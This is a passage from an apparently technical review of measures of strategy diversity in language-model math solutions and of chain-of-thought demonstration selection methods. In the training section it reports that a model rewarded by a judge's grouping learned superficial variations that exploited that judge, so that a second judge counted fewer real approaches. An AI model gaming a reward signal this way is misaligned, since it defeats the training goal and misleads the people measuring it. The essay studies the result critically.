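RPD = (d₁ + … + dₘ)/m

Here a₁, …, aₘ are the steps of the shorter solution and b₁, …, bₙ those of the longer one. If the shorter solution has three steps, at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 from their closest matches, RPD is 0.3.

RPD matches steps only from the shorter solution to the longer one, so that extra detail doesn't count as a new strategy. Suppose a three-step solution has a fuller version that restates each step at a distance of 0.1 from the original and adds three checks, each 0.7 from every step in the short version. RPD is then 0.1. Matching in the other direction would give (3 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.7)/6 = 0.4. A step can match any step of the other solution, so two solutions that handle the same cases in a different order also get a low score.

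These choices have drawbacks. If a long chain of thought tries the derivative and then switches to completing the square, every step of a short solution by either method will have a close match in it, so RPD will be low for both. Ignoring order makes it hard to distinguish between working forwards from the given facts and working backwards from the goal, if the steps are otherwise alike. Final steps that many methods share also lower the average. If the derivative and vertex solutions differ by 0.4 in how they find x = 2 but have the same last step, their RPD is only 0.2.

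Ju and colleagues also score each problem to find those whose solutions differ most. They calculate each solution's average RPD from all the others and take the highest average. If nine solutions are the same and a tenth is 0.5 away from them, the average over all pairs is only 0.1, but the highest individual average is 0.5. This score is good at detecting that an alternative exists, but it doesn't measure how many there are. Scoring a problem with 16 solutions takes 16 summaries and 120 pairwise comparisons.

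### Having a judge group the solutions

A language model can also sort the solutions directly. In *Rewarding the Rare*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a judge model the problem and all the solutions in one prompt, with instructions to group them by their main idea. In their example, two solutions to x² − 5x + 6 = 0 use the quadratic formula, one showing more of the algebra than the other, and a third factors the expression. The judge should group these into two clusters.

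Lee and colleagues have GPT-5.2 group correct solutions into clusters, in batches of at most eight. To merge matching clusters from different batches, they then take one solution from each cluster and have the model group those. Grouping up to 64 solutions to each of 150 problems costs about $7.

The number of clusters depends on the instructions given to the judge. In early trials, Lee and colleagues found that their judge separated solutions that differed only in notation or layout, so in the final prompt they tell it to merge doubtful cases. The judge prompt in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) instead counts two solutions as different if they differ meaningfully in crucial intermediate steps, even if they share a general approach. Orney and colleagues also have their judge ignore the final answer, so that an arithmetic slip doesn't separate a solution from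 others that use the same method.

A plain count of clusters grows with the number of solutions. To compare models fairly, Lee and colleagues use the expected number of distinct approaches in N correct solutions. If approach i accounts for a share pᵢ of a model's correct solutions, then the chance that it is missing from N independent samples is (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ. The expected number of approaches is

Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ].

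With N = 4 samples and shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the expected number of distinct approaches is 0.998 + 0.344 + 0.344, or about 1.69. With three equal shares, it is about 2.41. Both models use three approaches, but four samples from the model with equal shares will usually show more of them.

In practice, the shares are unknown and a researcher has M solutions, with nᵢ of them in cluster i. The unbiased estimate replaces (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ with the chance that N of these solutions, drawn without replacement, all come from outside the cluster:

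Σᵢ [1 − C(M − nᵢ, N)/C(M, N)]

C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from M. For the quadratic problem, with clusters of two, one and one, a random pair of solutions contains on average 5/6 + 1/2 + 1/2 ≈ 1.83 approaches. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, 16 correct solutions from the base version of Qwen2.5-3B contained 2.30 approaches on average. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, the average was 2.13.

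The same clusters can be summarized in other ways. *FlowBalance* (2026) uses Simpson diversity among correct solutions, which is the chance that two random ones belong to different clusters, or 1 − Σpᵢ². This is 0.34 for the uneven shares above and 0.67 for the equal ones. *Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths* (2026) defines "useful diversity" as the number of clusters among correct answers divided by the number of correct answers. This avoids rewarding varied but wrong solutions. However, a model with a single correct answer gets the maximum of 1, while one with 16 correct answers in four clusters gets 0.25, so the ratio is only fair for comparing sets with equal numbers of correct answers.

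*UCS* (Xin, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds an estimate of the clusters that a set of demonstrations hasn't reached to the number it has. It clusters embeddings of the questions in the pool, then applies a Good–Turing estimator, which ecologists also use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If f₁ clusters appear once in the set, f₂ appear twice and so on, the basic estimate is that a second sample of the same size would contain f₁ − f₂ + f₃ − … new clusters. For example, if ten demonstrations cover seven clusters, four of them once and three twice, the estimate adds 4 − 3 = 1, for a total of 8. Ten demonstrations from ten different clusters would score 20. The published version reduces the weight of the later terms to make the estimate more stable. Preparing a dataset takes 38 to 57 seconds, and selection typically takes up to three more seconds in the recommended combinations.

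The estimator is designed for random samples, but the program picks demonstrations partly because they make the estimate high. The estimate may also be unnecessary, since the program has already clustered the entire pool and could count the missing clusters directly. Xin and colleagues also embed only the questions, so all four quadratic solutions would belong to one cluster.

### Checking against a list

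The most direct measure of coverage is the share of a reference list that a set contains:

coverage = (listed strategies present in the set) / (strategies on the list)

Building the list of strategies takes the most work. Yang and colleagues built theirs from solutions on Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. Two pairs of people independently grouped the solutions to 30 of the 80 problems, with 93.3% agreement, and settled their disagreements by discussion before the other 50 problems were coded. To score models, Yang and colleagues used two language models to match each of 924 generated solutions to the list. The two models' matches differed for 184 solutions, which people then decided.

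Of the 217 listed strategies, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 150, or 69.1%, and the four tested models together found 175, or 80.6%. The results also depend on the number of runs. On 20 problems with 55 listed strategies, GPT-5.4 found 28 in its first run and 34 after a second.

Coverage also depends on the list of strategies. The models produced 50 valid strategies that weren't on the original list. Adding them would raise the total to 267 and put DeepSeek-V3.2 just ahead of GPT-5.4, which leads on the original list. In the quadratic problem, the four solutions would cover 3/4 of a list containing completing the square, the derivative, the vertex formula and an argument from symmetry. They would cover all of a list containing only the first two methods.

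### One problem, several counts

Applied to the four quadratic solutions, the counting measures disagree about both the number of groups and their members:

| What is counted | Solutions that count as the same | Count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wordings | none | 4 |
| Strategies, fine relation | the two that complete the square | 3 |
| Strategies, coarse relation | the two that complete the square and the vertex formula | 2 |
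| Operation patterns | the two that complete the square; the derivative and the vertex formula | 2 |
| Connected components | all four | 1 |
| Questions | all four | 1 |

If a judge compares solutions in pairs and links the vertex formula to both the derivative and completing the square, all four solutions form one connected component, so the count is one.

Both relations give a count of two, but they group the solutions differently. Someone who picks one solution per operation pattern might choose completing the square and the vertex formula, which the coarse relation treats as a single strategy. An experiment can therefore vary the operation pattern without varying the strategy.

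### Which measures report coverage

Distinct equations, mean pairwise distance, the Vendi Score and RPD measure diversity, because they compare solutions only with each other. The expected number of approaches also measures diversity, although Lee and colleagues call it "approach coverage". Dividing it by the number of approaches on some list would give a coverage figure. For example, dividing 1.69 by the three approaches the model is known to use gives 56%, but that is coverage of the model's own approaches, so a model with only one approach would score 100%.

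Set-BSR does measure coverage, but of the query's tokens, so using it relies on the assumption that the wording shows what the solution needs. That assumption is often reasonable for a calendar request, where "manager" signals that the program must look someone up. It is less reasonable for a question asking for the minimum of |x − 1| + |x − 2| + |x − 4|. Questions about the minimum of a quadratic match most of its words, but their solutions don't show how to work through the intervals.

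The estimate from Xin and colleagues measures coverage of the clusters in the demonstration pool, as a number of clusters rather than a share. It relies on the assumptions that the pool contains what future queries will need and that different clusters of questions require different reasoning.

Coverage can be computed as the share of recorded strategies on a reference list that appear in the demonstrations. This assumes that the list is reasonably complete and that every method on it is worth having. Someone must also have solved the problem already. For a new query, a system would have to predict the useful strategies before choosing demonstrations that cover them, much as Levy and colleagues predicted which pieces of program a request would need.

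## Do the measures detect strategies or only wording?

Most text-based measures can tell a set of solutions that all use one method from a set that mixes two, but they do much worse with finer differences. The tests that show this compare solutions to the same problem, whereas a prompt usually contains different problems. The tests also all rely on human judgements of what counts as a different strategy, so their reliability depends on how well people agree.

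### Do people agree on what a strategy is?

Lee and colleagues define two solutions as taking different approaches if they differ meaningfully in mathematical tools, set-up or viewpoint, such as using geometry with or without coordinates. To test whether people can apply this definition, they used 80 pairs of correct solutions to 20 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. The researchers judged that half of the pairs shared an approach and half did not. Two annotators from a group of 17 graduate students with engineering-related degrees labelled each pair. They agreed on 64 pairs, or 80%, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. Agreement was 91% on algebra but only 67% on geometry and on counting and probability, so the human labels are a rather unreliable reference for those two subjects. Lee and colleagues also kept only problems for which they could find two clear pairs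 of each kind, so ordinary solutions may be harder to classify.

The researchers settled the 16 disputed pairs themselves. Their language-model judge, GPT-5.2, matched 85% of the final labels, a higher rate than the annotators' agreement with each other. It matched 62 of the 64 undisputed pairs, which implies it matched only 6 of the 16 disputed ones, fewer than a coin flip would on average. The instruction to merge doubtful cases may have caused some of these mismatches. Either way, the judge is reliable only on pairs that people agree about.

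Agreement looks better between the coders who built the human list of strategies for Yang and colleagues. They agreed 93.3% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.865 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). However, the researchers matched up the coders' provisional labels for each problem before comparing which labels each coder had marked as present. That may hide some disagreement about where one strategy ends and another begins.

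Yang and colleagues asked four models to solve each problem with several distinct strategies. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 184 distinct valid strategies, DeepSeek-V3.2 152, GPT-5.4 151 and Claude Opus 4.6 110, compared with 217 on the human list. The models fell furthest short of the human list in geometry and number theory. When asked for a single solution, the same models answered 95% to 100% of the problems correctly, so accuracy is a poor guide to how many strategies a model can produce.

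GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash labelled this output, so GPT-5.4 was labelling its own solutions. In a sample of labels on which the two models agreed, human coders chose the same strategy only 84.7% of the time. With that much disagreement, the difference between 152 and 151 is too small to interpret, but the difference between 184 and 110 is probably real.

One published example shows that a wrong label can remain in the final coding. The problem asks for the area of overlap between two triangles inside a regular hexagon. GPT-5.4 divided the overlap into a central triangle and three smaller ones, then added their areas. Both labelling models and the final coding classified this solution as geometric transformation, which means mapping the figure to a simpler one. But the solution never transforms the figure, and decomposition, a separate strategy on the list, seems to fit better.

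### Shared text and rewording

Lee and colleagues compared the human labels with two common measures. One is bigram distance, the share of adjacent word pairs in two solutions that appear in only one of them. The other is the cosine distance between the two solutions' embeddings. Both distances were often larger between two solutions with the same approach than between two with different approaches.

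Solutions to the same problem share a lot of text even when their methods differ. One example problem asks for the length of an angle bisector in a triangle with sides of 9, 12 and 15. All six solutions begin by using the angle bisector theorem to divide the side of length 9 into parts of 5 and 4. Four then apply a formula for the bisector's length, one uses Stewart's theorem and one uses the law of cosines. They all get 4√10. The methods differ only in a few lines at the end, so the difference has little effect on a distance between whole texts.

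To measure this effect, Lee and colleagues calculated the share of a problem's correct solutions that contain each word of a given solution. The average share was 61.2% for the median problem. Both distances were much worse at separating the human labels on problems above that median than on those below it.

Rewording causes the opposite error, making solutions with the same approach look different. A language model rewrote solutions without changing their approach, for example by turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0. After these small changes, solutions with the same approach measured further apart than original solutions with different approaches. Changing the whole presentation as well, such as from a detailed explanation to a compact one, increased the distance only slightly.

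### Counting more than two approaches

Lee and colleagues then tested five measures on 469 problems that allow several approaches. The measures were bigram distance, Self-BLEU (another measure of word overlap), cosine distance, distinct equations and Reasoning Path Divergence (RPD). To find the problems, they had GPT-5.2 propose four approaches to each candidate problem and kept the approaches that led a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to a correct answer. They then kept the problems with at least three remaining approaches that GPT-5.2 judged to be distinct.

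For each problem, they drew 32 solutions from each of three base models and had the judge group the correct ones by approach. They built pairs of four-solution sets in which one set had one more approach than the other. A measure succeeds if it gives the more varied set the higher score, and guessing succeeds half the time. Only 57 to 60 problems per model had enough solutions to compare a set of three approaches with a set of four.

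All five measures distinguished one approach from two well, but their success rates dropped substantially for two against three and three against four. This drop occurred with solutions from all three models. Lee and colleagues conclude that the measures detect coarse contrasts but are less reliable for finer ones.

Some of that drop comes from the design of the test. Four solutions make six pairs, and the number of pairs with different approaches changes as follows:

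| Comparison | Solutions per approach, less varied set | Solutions per approach, more varied set | Pairs with different approaches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One approach against two | 4 | 2, 2 | 0 against 4 |
| Two against three | 2, 2 | 2, 1, 1 | 4 against 5 |
| Three against four | 2, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 against 6 |

For a measure that averages over pairs, the difference to detect is therefore four times as large in the first comparison. A perfect measure would still rank every set correctly, so the drop shows that the measures are noisy, but not that they respond only to wording.

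A test on individual pairs avoids this problem. A measure succeeds if it gives a larger distance to a pair with different approaches than to a pair with the same approach. Success rates were similar to those for comparing one approach with two. Cosine distance was the weakest measure for all three models, and bigram distance was the strongest for two of them. RPD did no better than bigram distance, even though it first uses a language model to summarise the steps.

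The same filter shows that some datasets allow much more variety in strategy than others. It accepted 48.6% of the problems in OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level questions, and 32.9% of the MATH training problems, but only 9 of 1,319 problems (0.7%) in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The GSM8K figure is low partly because the filter rejects problems with very short solutions and the judge must treat a problem that reduces to one standard equation as having a single approach. Even so, demonstrations chosen from GSM8K for their diversity probably differ far more in their questions and operations than in their strategies.

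### How often RPD finds a second strategy

Ju and colleagues had tested RPD differently and got a more favourable result. They took 100 problems, each with at least ten long solutions, and had each method pick the two solutions it rated most different. A language-model judge then decided whether the two used different strategies.

The judge itself makes mistakes. On 100 pairs labelled by people, it recognised 41 of the 50 with different strategies, but it also called 13 of the 50 with the same strategy different. If p is the true share of pairs with different strategies, the judge should therefore report about 0.82p + 0.26(1 − p). Solving for p gives the last column:

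| Method of picking the pair | Success according to the judge | Estimate corrected for the judge's errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 27% | 2% |
| Embeddings of whole solutions | 40% | 25% |
| Choice by a language model | 44% | 32% |
| Embeddings of summaries | 48% | 39% |
| RPD | 53% | 48% |

The corrected numbers are rough, since each error rate comes from only 50 pairs. But they suggest that most of random choice's successes were false alarms, and that RPD's advantage over random choice is larger than it first appears. RPD's lead over summary embeddings is less certain, because it is only five problems out of 100.

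The uncorrected 53% also seems too high, because 58% of the problems in the same collection had solutions with essentially one strategy. No method can find a second strategy for those problems, so the success rate on a random sample should be at most about 42%. The corrected 48% is within sampling error of that limit. The 53% and 58% figures also came from different judge prompts, which may have led to different criteria for counting two strategies as distinct.

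In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find the constant term of (x² + 2x + 1)(x² − 3x − 2) + (x² − 2x − 1)(x² + 4x + 3). One solution expands everything, while the other multiplies only the constants, which gives −2 − 3 = −5. The distance between the embeddings of the full solutions was smaller than for most pairs in the collection, but the pair's RPD was in the top 14%. It is debatable whether the shortcut is a different strategy or the same one with less work.

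Ju and colleagues looked for the most different pair among long solutions, while Lee and colleagues compared typical pairs of ordinary solutions from base models. RPD may therefore help find an alternative in a large collection of long solutions, even if it is not a good general measure of strategic difference.

### Rewarding variety during training

If a measure tracks strategies, training a model to score higher on it should produce more strategies. Lee and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning. They first rewarded correct answers using GRPO, a common method in which a model answers each problem several times and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. After 100 training steps on MATH problems, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on OlympiadBench rose from 15.19% to 27.81%, but the expected number of approaches in 16 correct solutions fell from 2.302 to 1.786.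 Repeating the training with three random seeds gave an average of 1.707 approaches, with a standard deviation of 0.091. For Qwen2.5-7B, the number fell from 1.956 to 1.761.

They then added rewards for diversity, using a method called DIVER, and measured the results with GPT-5.2, which took no part in the training:

| Training of Qwen2.5-3B | Approaches, GPT-5.2 judge | Approaches, Qwen judge | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
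| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.302 | 2.031 | 15.19 | 60.30 |
| GRPO | 1.786 | 1.702 | 27.81 | 64.44 |
| Reward for varied wording | 1.519 | not reported | 28.22 | 65.93 |
| Reward for varied equations | 1.884 | not reported | 29.31 | 66.67 |
| Judge reward, 1/√n | 1.426 | 1.657 | 29.71 | 65.04 |
| Judge reward, smoothed 1/√n | 1.499 | 1.786 | 29.43 | 64.30 |
| Judge reward, 1/n | 1.492 | 1.708 | 29.53 | 66.22 |

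The reward for varied wording kept the wording varied, but the model still used fewer approaches. Between steps 25 and 100, 80.6% of the gain in textual diversity came from greater variation among solutions with the same approach. The reward for varied equations looks slightly better than GRPO in the table, but the two methods' results overlap across three seeds.

In the last three rows, the reward depends directly on a judge's grouping of answers by approach. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, grouped the correct answers during training because GPT-5.2 would have cost too much. Each answer in a group of n received a bonus of 1/√n, or one of two variants, so answers in smaller groups received larger bonuses. Under the 1/√n bonus, eight correct answers in one group get 0.35 each, for a total of 2.83. If the judge splits them into two groups of four, they get 0.5 each, for a total of 4.

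The model earns the larger bonus whether the second group uses a new method or only looks different to this judge, and superficial changes are probably easier to learn. The results are consistent with the model having learned such changes. With the 1/√n reward, the number of approaches fell by 18% according to the Qwen judge but by 38% according to GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 counted more approaches than the Qwen judge before training but fewer afterwards. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model exploited the preferences of the judge that rewarded it.

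Yet the reward didn't raise even the Qwen judge's count above its starting value of 2.031, so the model never learned to get higher counts from that judge either. The experiment also covers only one model size. It shows that a judge can agree well with people on ordinary solutions and still be a poor training target. Using a judge as a training target differs from using it once to choose demonstrations.

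Pass@32 rose in every row while the number of approaches fell. A model can evidently get better at finding a correct answer in 32 attempts while using fewer methods, at least when it also becomes much more accurate.

### What varied approaches add at test time

To isolate the benefit of variety, Lee and colleagues kept the average quality of the solutions equal. They gave a model written plans for different approaches to a problem and drew several solutions from each plan. Then they built sets of the same size that covered one, two or four approaches. These are the accuracies for sets of 16 solutions:

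| Model | Majority vote, one approach | Majority vote, four approaches | Pass@16, one approach | Pass@16, four approaches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.1 | 64.9 | 81.7 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.0 | 57.4 | 69.3 | 77.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.2 | 71.6 | 83.9 | 89.2 |

Letting a separate scoring model choose the best solution gave similar gains. This is partly because all 16 attempts tend to fail if they use one approach that the model can't carry out, whereas attempts spread across four approaches are less likely to all fail.

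GPT-5.2 wrote these plans, and the filter had removed those that didn't work. When GPT-4o-mini had to think of its own approaches, the gain from majority voting shrank from 6.4 points to 2.4. These results are good evidence for sampling solutions by several methods. But each solution came from a separate prompt with one plan, so the results don't show that a model benefits from seeing several methods in the same prompt.

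In another experiment, closer to demonstrations, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-4B on responses that each contained three solutions to one problem. The solutions used different approaches for the first copy and a single approach in three formats for the second: numbered steps, compact equations and a detailed explanation. When the models wrote three solutions per response on OlympiadBench, an average of 67.6% of the first copy's solutions were correct, against 55.5% of the second's. The share of problems with at least one correct solution differed less, at 69.8% against 65.8%, and on the harder AIME problems it was slightly lower for the first copy. With an ordinary prompt for one solution, the two copies scored almost the same, 69.0% and 68.3%.

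Training on different strategies thus helped the model write several solutions, but had little effect on its ability to write a single one. The gain was 11.7 points on problems whose alternative approaches the model could carry out, and 3.5 points on 30 problems whose alternatives it could not. The smaller gain could be due to chance.

### Different problems in one prompt

All of these tests of the measures compare solutions to the same problem. A prompt with eight demonstrations, however, usually contains eight different problems with one solution each. These solutions don't share setup text, so the measures rate them as very different even if they all use the same method. A high diversity score may then reflect only a variety of topics.

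Labels defined for one problem, like those of Yang and colleagues, don't carry over to other problems either. Strategy 1 for the coloured towers is unrelated to strategy 1 for the hexagon, and matching strategies by name wouldn't help. "Splitting into cases" means sorting towers by the missing colour in one problem, but for the minimum of |x − 1| + |x − 2| + |x − 4| it means going through intervals of the number line. Seeing one may or may not help a model with the other. Yang and colleagues explicitly avoid assuming that such labels mean the same thing in different problems.

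The 30 templates of Liang and colleagues, based on well-known guides to problem solving, apply across problems. A language model extracts the reasoning patterns in a solution and fixed rules match them to templates, so one can count strategies across a whole prompt. But a common label is useful only if people agree that the solutions under it share a method. Lee and colleagues measured agreement within single problems, which doesn't establish agreement across them.

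Research on retrieval offers some indirect evidence. *MathNet* (2026) tests whether embeddings can find a mathematically equivalent version of a competition problem among 117,088 problems. The best models ranked the right one first only about 5% of the time, though it was often in the top ten. Rashid and Kellis (2026), in *Retrieved but not ranked*, tested two embedding models on 500 of these queries and found that neither ever ranked a heavily disguised match first. In at least 95% of the failures, the top-ranked problem was closer in wording to the query than the right one was. In one case, it was identical to the query except for a reversed inequality.

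That is a hard test because the collection contains decoys designed to look similar. The correct match is also a reworded version of the same problem, whereas detecting strategies requires matching different problems solved by the same method.

Rashid and Kellis also ran a test that separates the procedure from the object it is applied to, although it uses household tasks instead of mathematics. A query might ask an agent to heat an object and put it somewhere, and the correct match is a record of the same kind of task with a different object. The best embedding model ranked such a record first for 17.8% of queries, barely above the 15.3% expected by chance. When records with the same object also counted, its success rate was 75.4%. So the model usually found the right procedure, but mostly in a record about the same object. Someone using it to group demonstrations by procedure would partly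 be grouping them by object.

Georgiev, Drencheva and colleagues (2026) ran the closest mathematical test in *SABER-MATH*. For each of 1,000 problems, they collected 150 others with related topics, similar solution summaries or both. A language model repeatedly compared two of these candidates, with their solutions, and chose the one more relevant to the original problem. Georgiev and colleagues report checking the resulting ranking against human judgements.

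They scored retrieval methods by how closely they reproduced the top of that ranking, with 1 as a perfect score. Simple word matching scored about 0.41. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the embedding model behind both RPD and the cosine distances in Lee and colleagues' main tests, scored 0.61, and a version of Qwen3-8B trained for retrieval that requires reasoning scored 0.71. Adding the problem's solution to the query raised the last two scores to 0.66 and 0.80. Embeddings can therefore capture a good deal of mathematical relatedness across problems, and the choice of embedding model makes a large difference. But relevance in this benchmark combines topic, theorems and technique, so a high score doesn't show that a model can recognise technique alone. The benchmark also scores each candidate separately against a query, so it doesn't test whether a model can measure the range of methods in a set.

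Another idea is to remove information about the problem from the embedding. In *Towards Generalizable Representations of Mathematical Solution Strategies*, Pradhan, Prihar and Ottmar (2026) studied school students' solutions in an algebra game. In one task, a student turns 11 + 55 + y + 89 + 45 into 100 + y + 100 by combining numbers step by step. Pradhan and colleagues embed each expression and subtract the embedding of the previous one, so the result represents the change rather than the expression. A second network then turns the sequence of changes into one vector.

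They tested whether these vectors reveal which actions a student took and how efficient the solution was, and whether measures of variety based on the vectors are related to later learning. The actions, such as adding numbers or swapping terms, have the same meaning in all 252 problems of the game, so the test does work across problems. However, it mainly tests whether the vectors detect operations, which can differ even when the strategy is the same.

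None of these retrieval and embedding studies compares a diversity measure with human judgements of whether solutions to different problems share a strategy. Without that comparison, we know that a set of demonstrations chosen for diversity using embeddings varies in topic and wording, but not whether it varies in strategy.

It would be simple to test whether a measure detects strategies or only wording. Suppose two demonstrations show how to find the minimum of x² − 4x + 7, the first by completing the square and the second with the derivative. A third completes the square to find the centre of the circle x² + y² − 6x + 4y = 12, which is (3, −2). A measure of strategy should rate the first and third as most similar, whereas a measure of wording would probably pair the first two, because they share a question, an answer and most of their numbers.

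## Does choosing examples by reasoning pattern raise accuracy?

A method called Pattern-CoT chooses demonstrations by the operations their solutions perform, which are easier to detect across different problems than strategies are. With small models from 2023, it scored a few points higher on average than Auto-CoT, an older method that chooses demonstrations by the meaning of their questions. The gains are uneven, and they come from varying operations rather than strategies.

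### Auto-CoT: one question from each topic

In *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) wanted to avoid writing demonstrations by hand. A model will write its own chain of thought if the prompt ends with "Let's think step by step", but some of the results are wrong. A version of GPT-3 prompted this way got 128 of the 600 arithmetic word problems in MultiArith wrong.

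They first tried nearest-neighbour selection, where the demonstrations were the eight questions most similar to the query, with solutions written by the model. This scored 82.8%, while eight random questions scored 86.2%, apparently because similar questions lead to similar mistakes. One query was about how long a chef would take to cook "the rest" of some potatoes. The retrieved questions were the same problem with other numbers. In their solutions, the model had calculated the time for all the potatoes, and it repeated this mistake on the query. Of the 128 problems the model got wrong without demonstrations, it still got 46.9% wrong with similar demonstrations, but only 25.8% with random ones.

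Auto-CoT therefore chooses questions that differ from one another. It embeds every question and clusters the embeddings with k-means, which groups vectors around a chosen number of central points. For each cluster, it takes the question nearest the centre and has the model solve it. If the question is longer than 60 tokens or the solution has more than five steps, it moves on to the next nearest question. Taking one question per cluster limits how many demonstrations can come from a group of questions that the model often gets wrong. In one of eight MultiArith clusters, the model got 52.3% of the questions wrong.

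This supports varying the demonstrations to protect against wrong ones. When people wrote the solutions instead, choosing similar questions gave slightly higher accuracy than choosing random ones on GSM8K (48.0% against 47.6%) and clearly higher accuracy on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems (39.7% against 36.2%).

On ten datasets, Auto-CoT matched or beat handwritten demonstrations, with a median gain of 0.7 points. That comparison doesn't isolate variety either, because Auto-CoT built a new prompt for each dataset, while five of the six arithmetic datasets shared one handwritten prompt. The choice of question within each cluster also mattered. On MultiArith, using only correct demonstrations, Zhuosheng Zhang and colleagues got 93.7% with the questions nearest the cluster centres and 89.2% with random questions from the same clusters. Both sets had one question per cluster,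 so the 4.5-point difference didn't come from covering more clusters.

Later comparisons of clustering with other methods are mixed. In *Automatic Prompt Augmentation and Selection with Chain-of-Thought from Labeled Data*, Shum, Diao and Zhang (2023) found that clustering generally beat handwritten demonstrations but trailed their own learned selection by 2.6%. Most of the GSM8K examples it picked had three or four steps, so it missed the harder problems. In *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025), which tested Llama 3 8B on nine non-arithmetic tasks, clustering by embedding averaged 32.61 and random selection averaged 32.73.

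### Pattern-CoT: one solution from each group of operations

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Pattern-Aware Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*, argue that Auto-CoT clusters the wrong thing. Two questions about marbles may need different operations, and a question about marbles may need the same ones as a question about money. Clustering embeddings of the solutions didn't help much, because names and settings affect those embeddings too. Their method, which they called Pattern-CoT when they published it at the AAAI conference in 2025, removes everything except the operations:

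1. The model solves every question in the dataset after the instruction to think step by step.
2. A program extracts the operation tokens from each solution. These are mathematical symbols for arithmetic and keywords for other tasks. GSM8K and AQuA have longer lists than the four basic operations.
3. An embedding model turns each solution's tokens into a vector. A solution that only adds becomes the vector for "+".
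4. The k-means algorithm sorts these vectors into k clusters.
5. The solution nearest the centre of each cluster goes into the prompt with its question.

Like Auto-CoT, this approach produces one fixed prompt for the whole dataset. *CDW-CoT* (2025) criticises Auto-CoT for this and adapts the prompt to each query. Choosing examples whose reasoning resembles the query's tailors the prompt even more closely.

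The main experiments used the same numbers of examples as Auto-CoT, eight for most datasets and four for AQuA. The published version also gives a logarithmic formula for the number of examples, k. For AddSub, a set of 395 addition and subtraction problems, the formula gives 7.19 with base-10 logarithms, which rounds up to the eight already in use. The two settings should therefore be identical, but their reported AddSub scores differ, which suggests run-to-run noise. Some noise is likely because the models choose their words partly at random (at a temperature of 0.4).

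### Results on older models

The published version tests LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, released in 2023 and long since superseded, on eight datasets. These are three of the results for the 7B model:

| Dataset | Questions | Auto-CoT | Pattern-CoT | Difference in questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AQuA | 254 | 24.01 | 28.34 | 11 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 26.99 | 27.45 | 6 |
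| Coin flips | 500 | 51.20 | 59.40 | 41 |

Of the three differences, only the one on the coin task is clearly larger than the sampling error. The score there is still low for a yes-or-no task, where guessing gets about 50%. On AQuA, the standard error of a single score is about 2.8 points, so a 4.3-point difference could easily be due to chance. The GSM8K difference is negligible.

Yufeng Zhang and colleagues also report the best run of random selection, which beat Pattern-CoT on AddSub with the 7B model. This isn't strong evidence against Pattern-CoT, because a user who picks examples at random can't expect to get the best set. A fair test would compare Pattern-CoT with the average of many random draws.

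The earlier version of the paper gives a more detailed comparison, because it clusters the solutions in four ways. The scores are for LLaMA-2 7B, and the last row is a simple average:

| Dataset | Auto-CoT | Embeddings of solutions | Number of steps | Operations | Steps and operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiArith | 76.00 | 74.83 | 76.16 | 79.66 | 76.67 |
| GSM8K | 27.36 | 26.76 | 24.41 | 25.39 | 28.05 |
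| AddSub | 58.48 | 63.29 | 67.59 | 65.06 | 66.83 |
| AQuA | 24.01 | 24.80 | 29.13 | 25.19 | 29.92 |
| SingleEq | 64.96 | 66.92 | 66.14 | 71.85 | 71.06 |
| SVAMP | 43.80 | 47.19 | 47.59 | 48.50 | 50.10 |
| Coin flips | 51.20 | 48.00 | 48.00 | 59.40 | 58.40 |
| Dates | 44.71 | 43.08 | 44.44 | 47.96 | 46.07 |
| Shuffled objects | 32.53 | 31.66 | 33.33 | 32.26 | 32.53 |
| Average | 47.01 | 47.39 | 48.53 | 50.59 | 51.07 |

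Pattern-CoT drops Auto-CoT's limits on the length of questions and solutions, so the two methods differ in more than their clustering. The variant that clusters by embeddings of solutions is a better baseline because it has no length limits either. Clustering by operations beats it on eight of the nine datasets, by 3.2 points on average. This is the best evidence that choosing examples by operations helped this model.

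Choosing examples this way doesn't help on every dataset, though. On GSM8K, clustering by operations alone scored two points lower than Auto-CoT in this version of the paper. On AddSub and AQuA, clustering by the number of steps worked better than clustering by operations. You can tell almost nothing about how a problem was solved from the number of steps, so part of the benefit may come from showing solutions of different lengths.

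Even that benefit is unreliable. Yufeng Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen-7B, another small model from 2023, with three sets of solutions: the shortest, the longest, and a mix of lengths. The mixed set was outright best on three of nine datasets. The shortest set beat it on four, including coin flips (47.59 against 38.00).

They also tried Pattern-CoT with GPT-3.5, a larger model:

| Model | Dataset | No examples | Auto-CoT | Pattern-CoT |
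| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | AddSub | 83.29 | 81.26 | 83.54 |
| GPT-3.5 | AQuA | 59.44 | 58.66 | 62.38 |
| GPT-3.5 | SingleEq | 90.55 | 91.53 | 93.11 |
| Qwen-7B | AddSub | 54.93 | 62.53 | 67.59 |
| Qwen-7B | AQuA | 35.03 | 30.31 | 33.46 |
| Qwen-7B | SingleEq | 69.07 | 80.31 | 82.08 |

Pattern-CoT beat Auto-CoT in all six comparisons. But with GPT-3.5 on AddSub, it got only one more question right out of 395 than a prompt without examples, and with Qwen-7B on AQuA, it did worse than the prompt without examples.

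### Do the chosen examples cover the reasoning?

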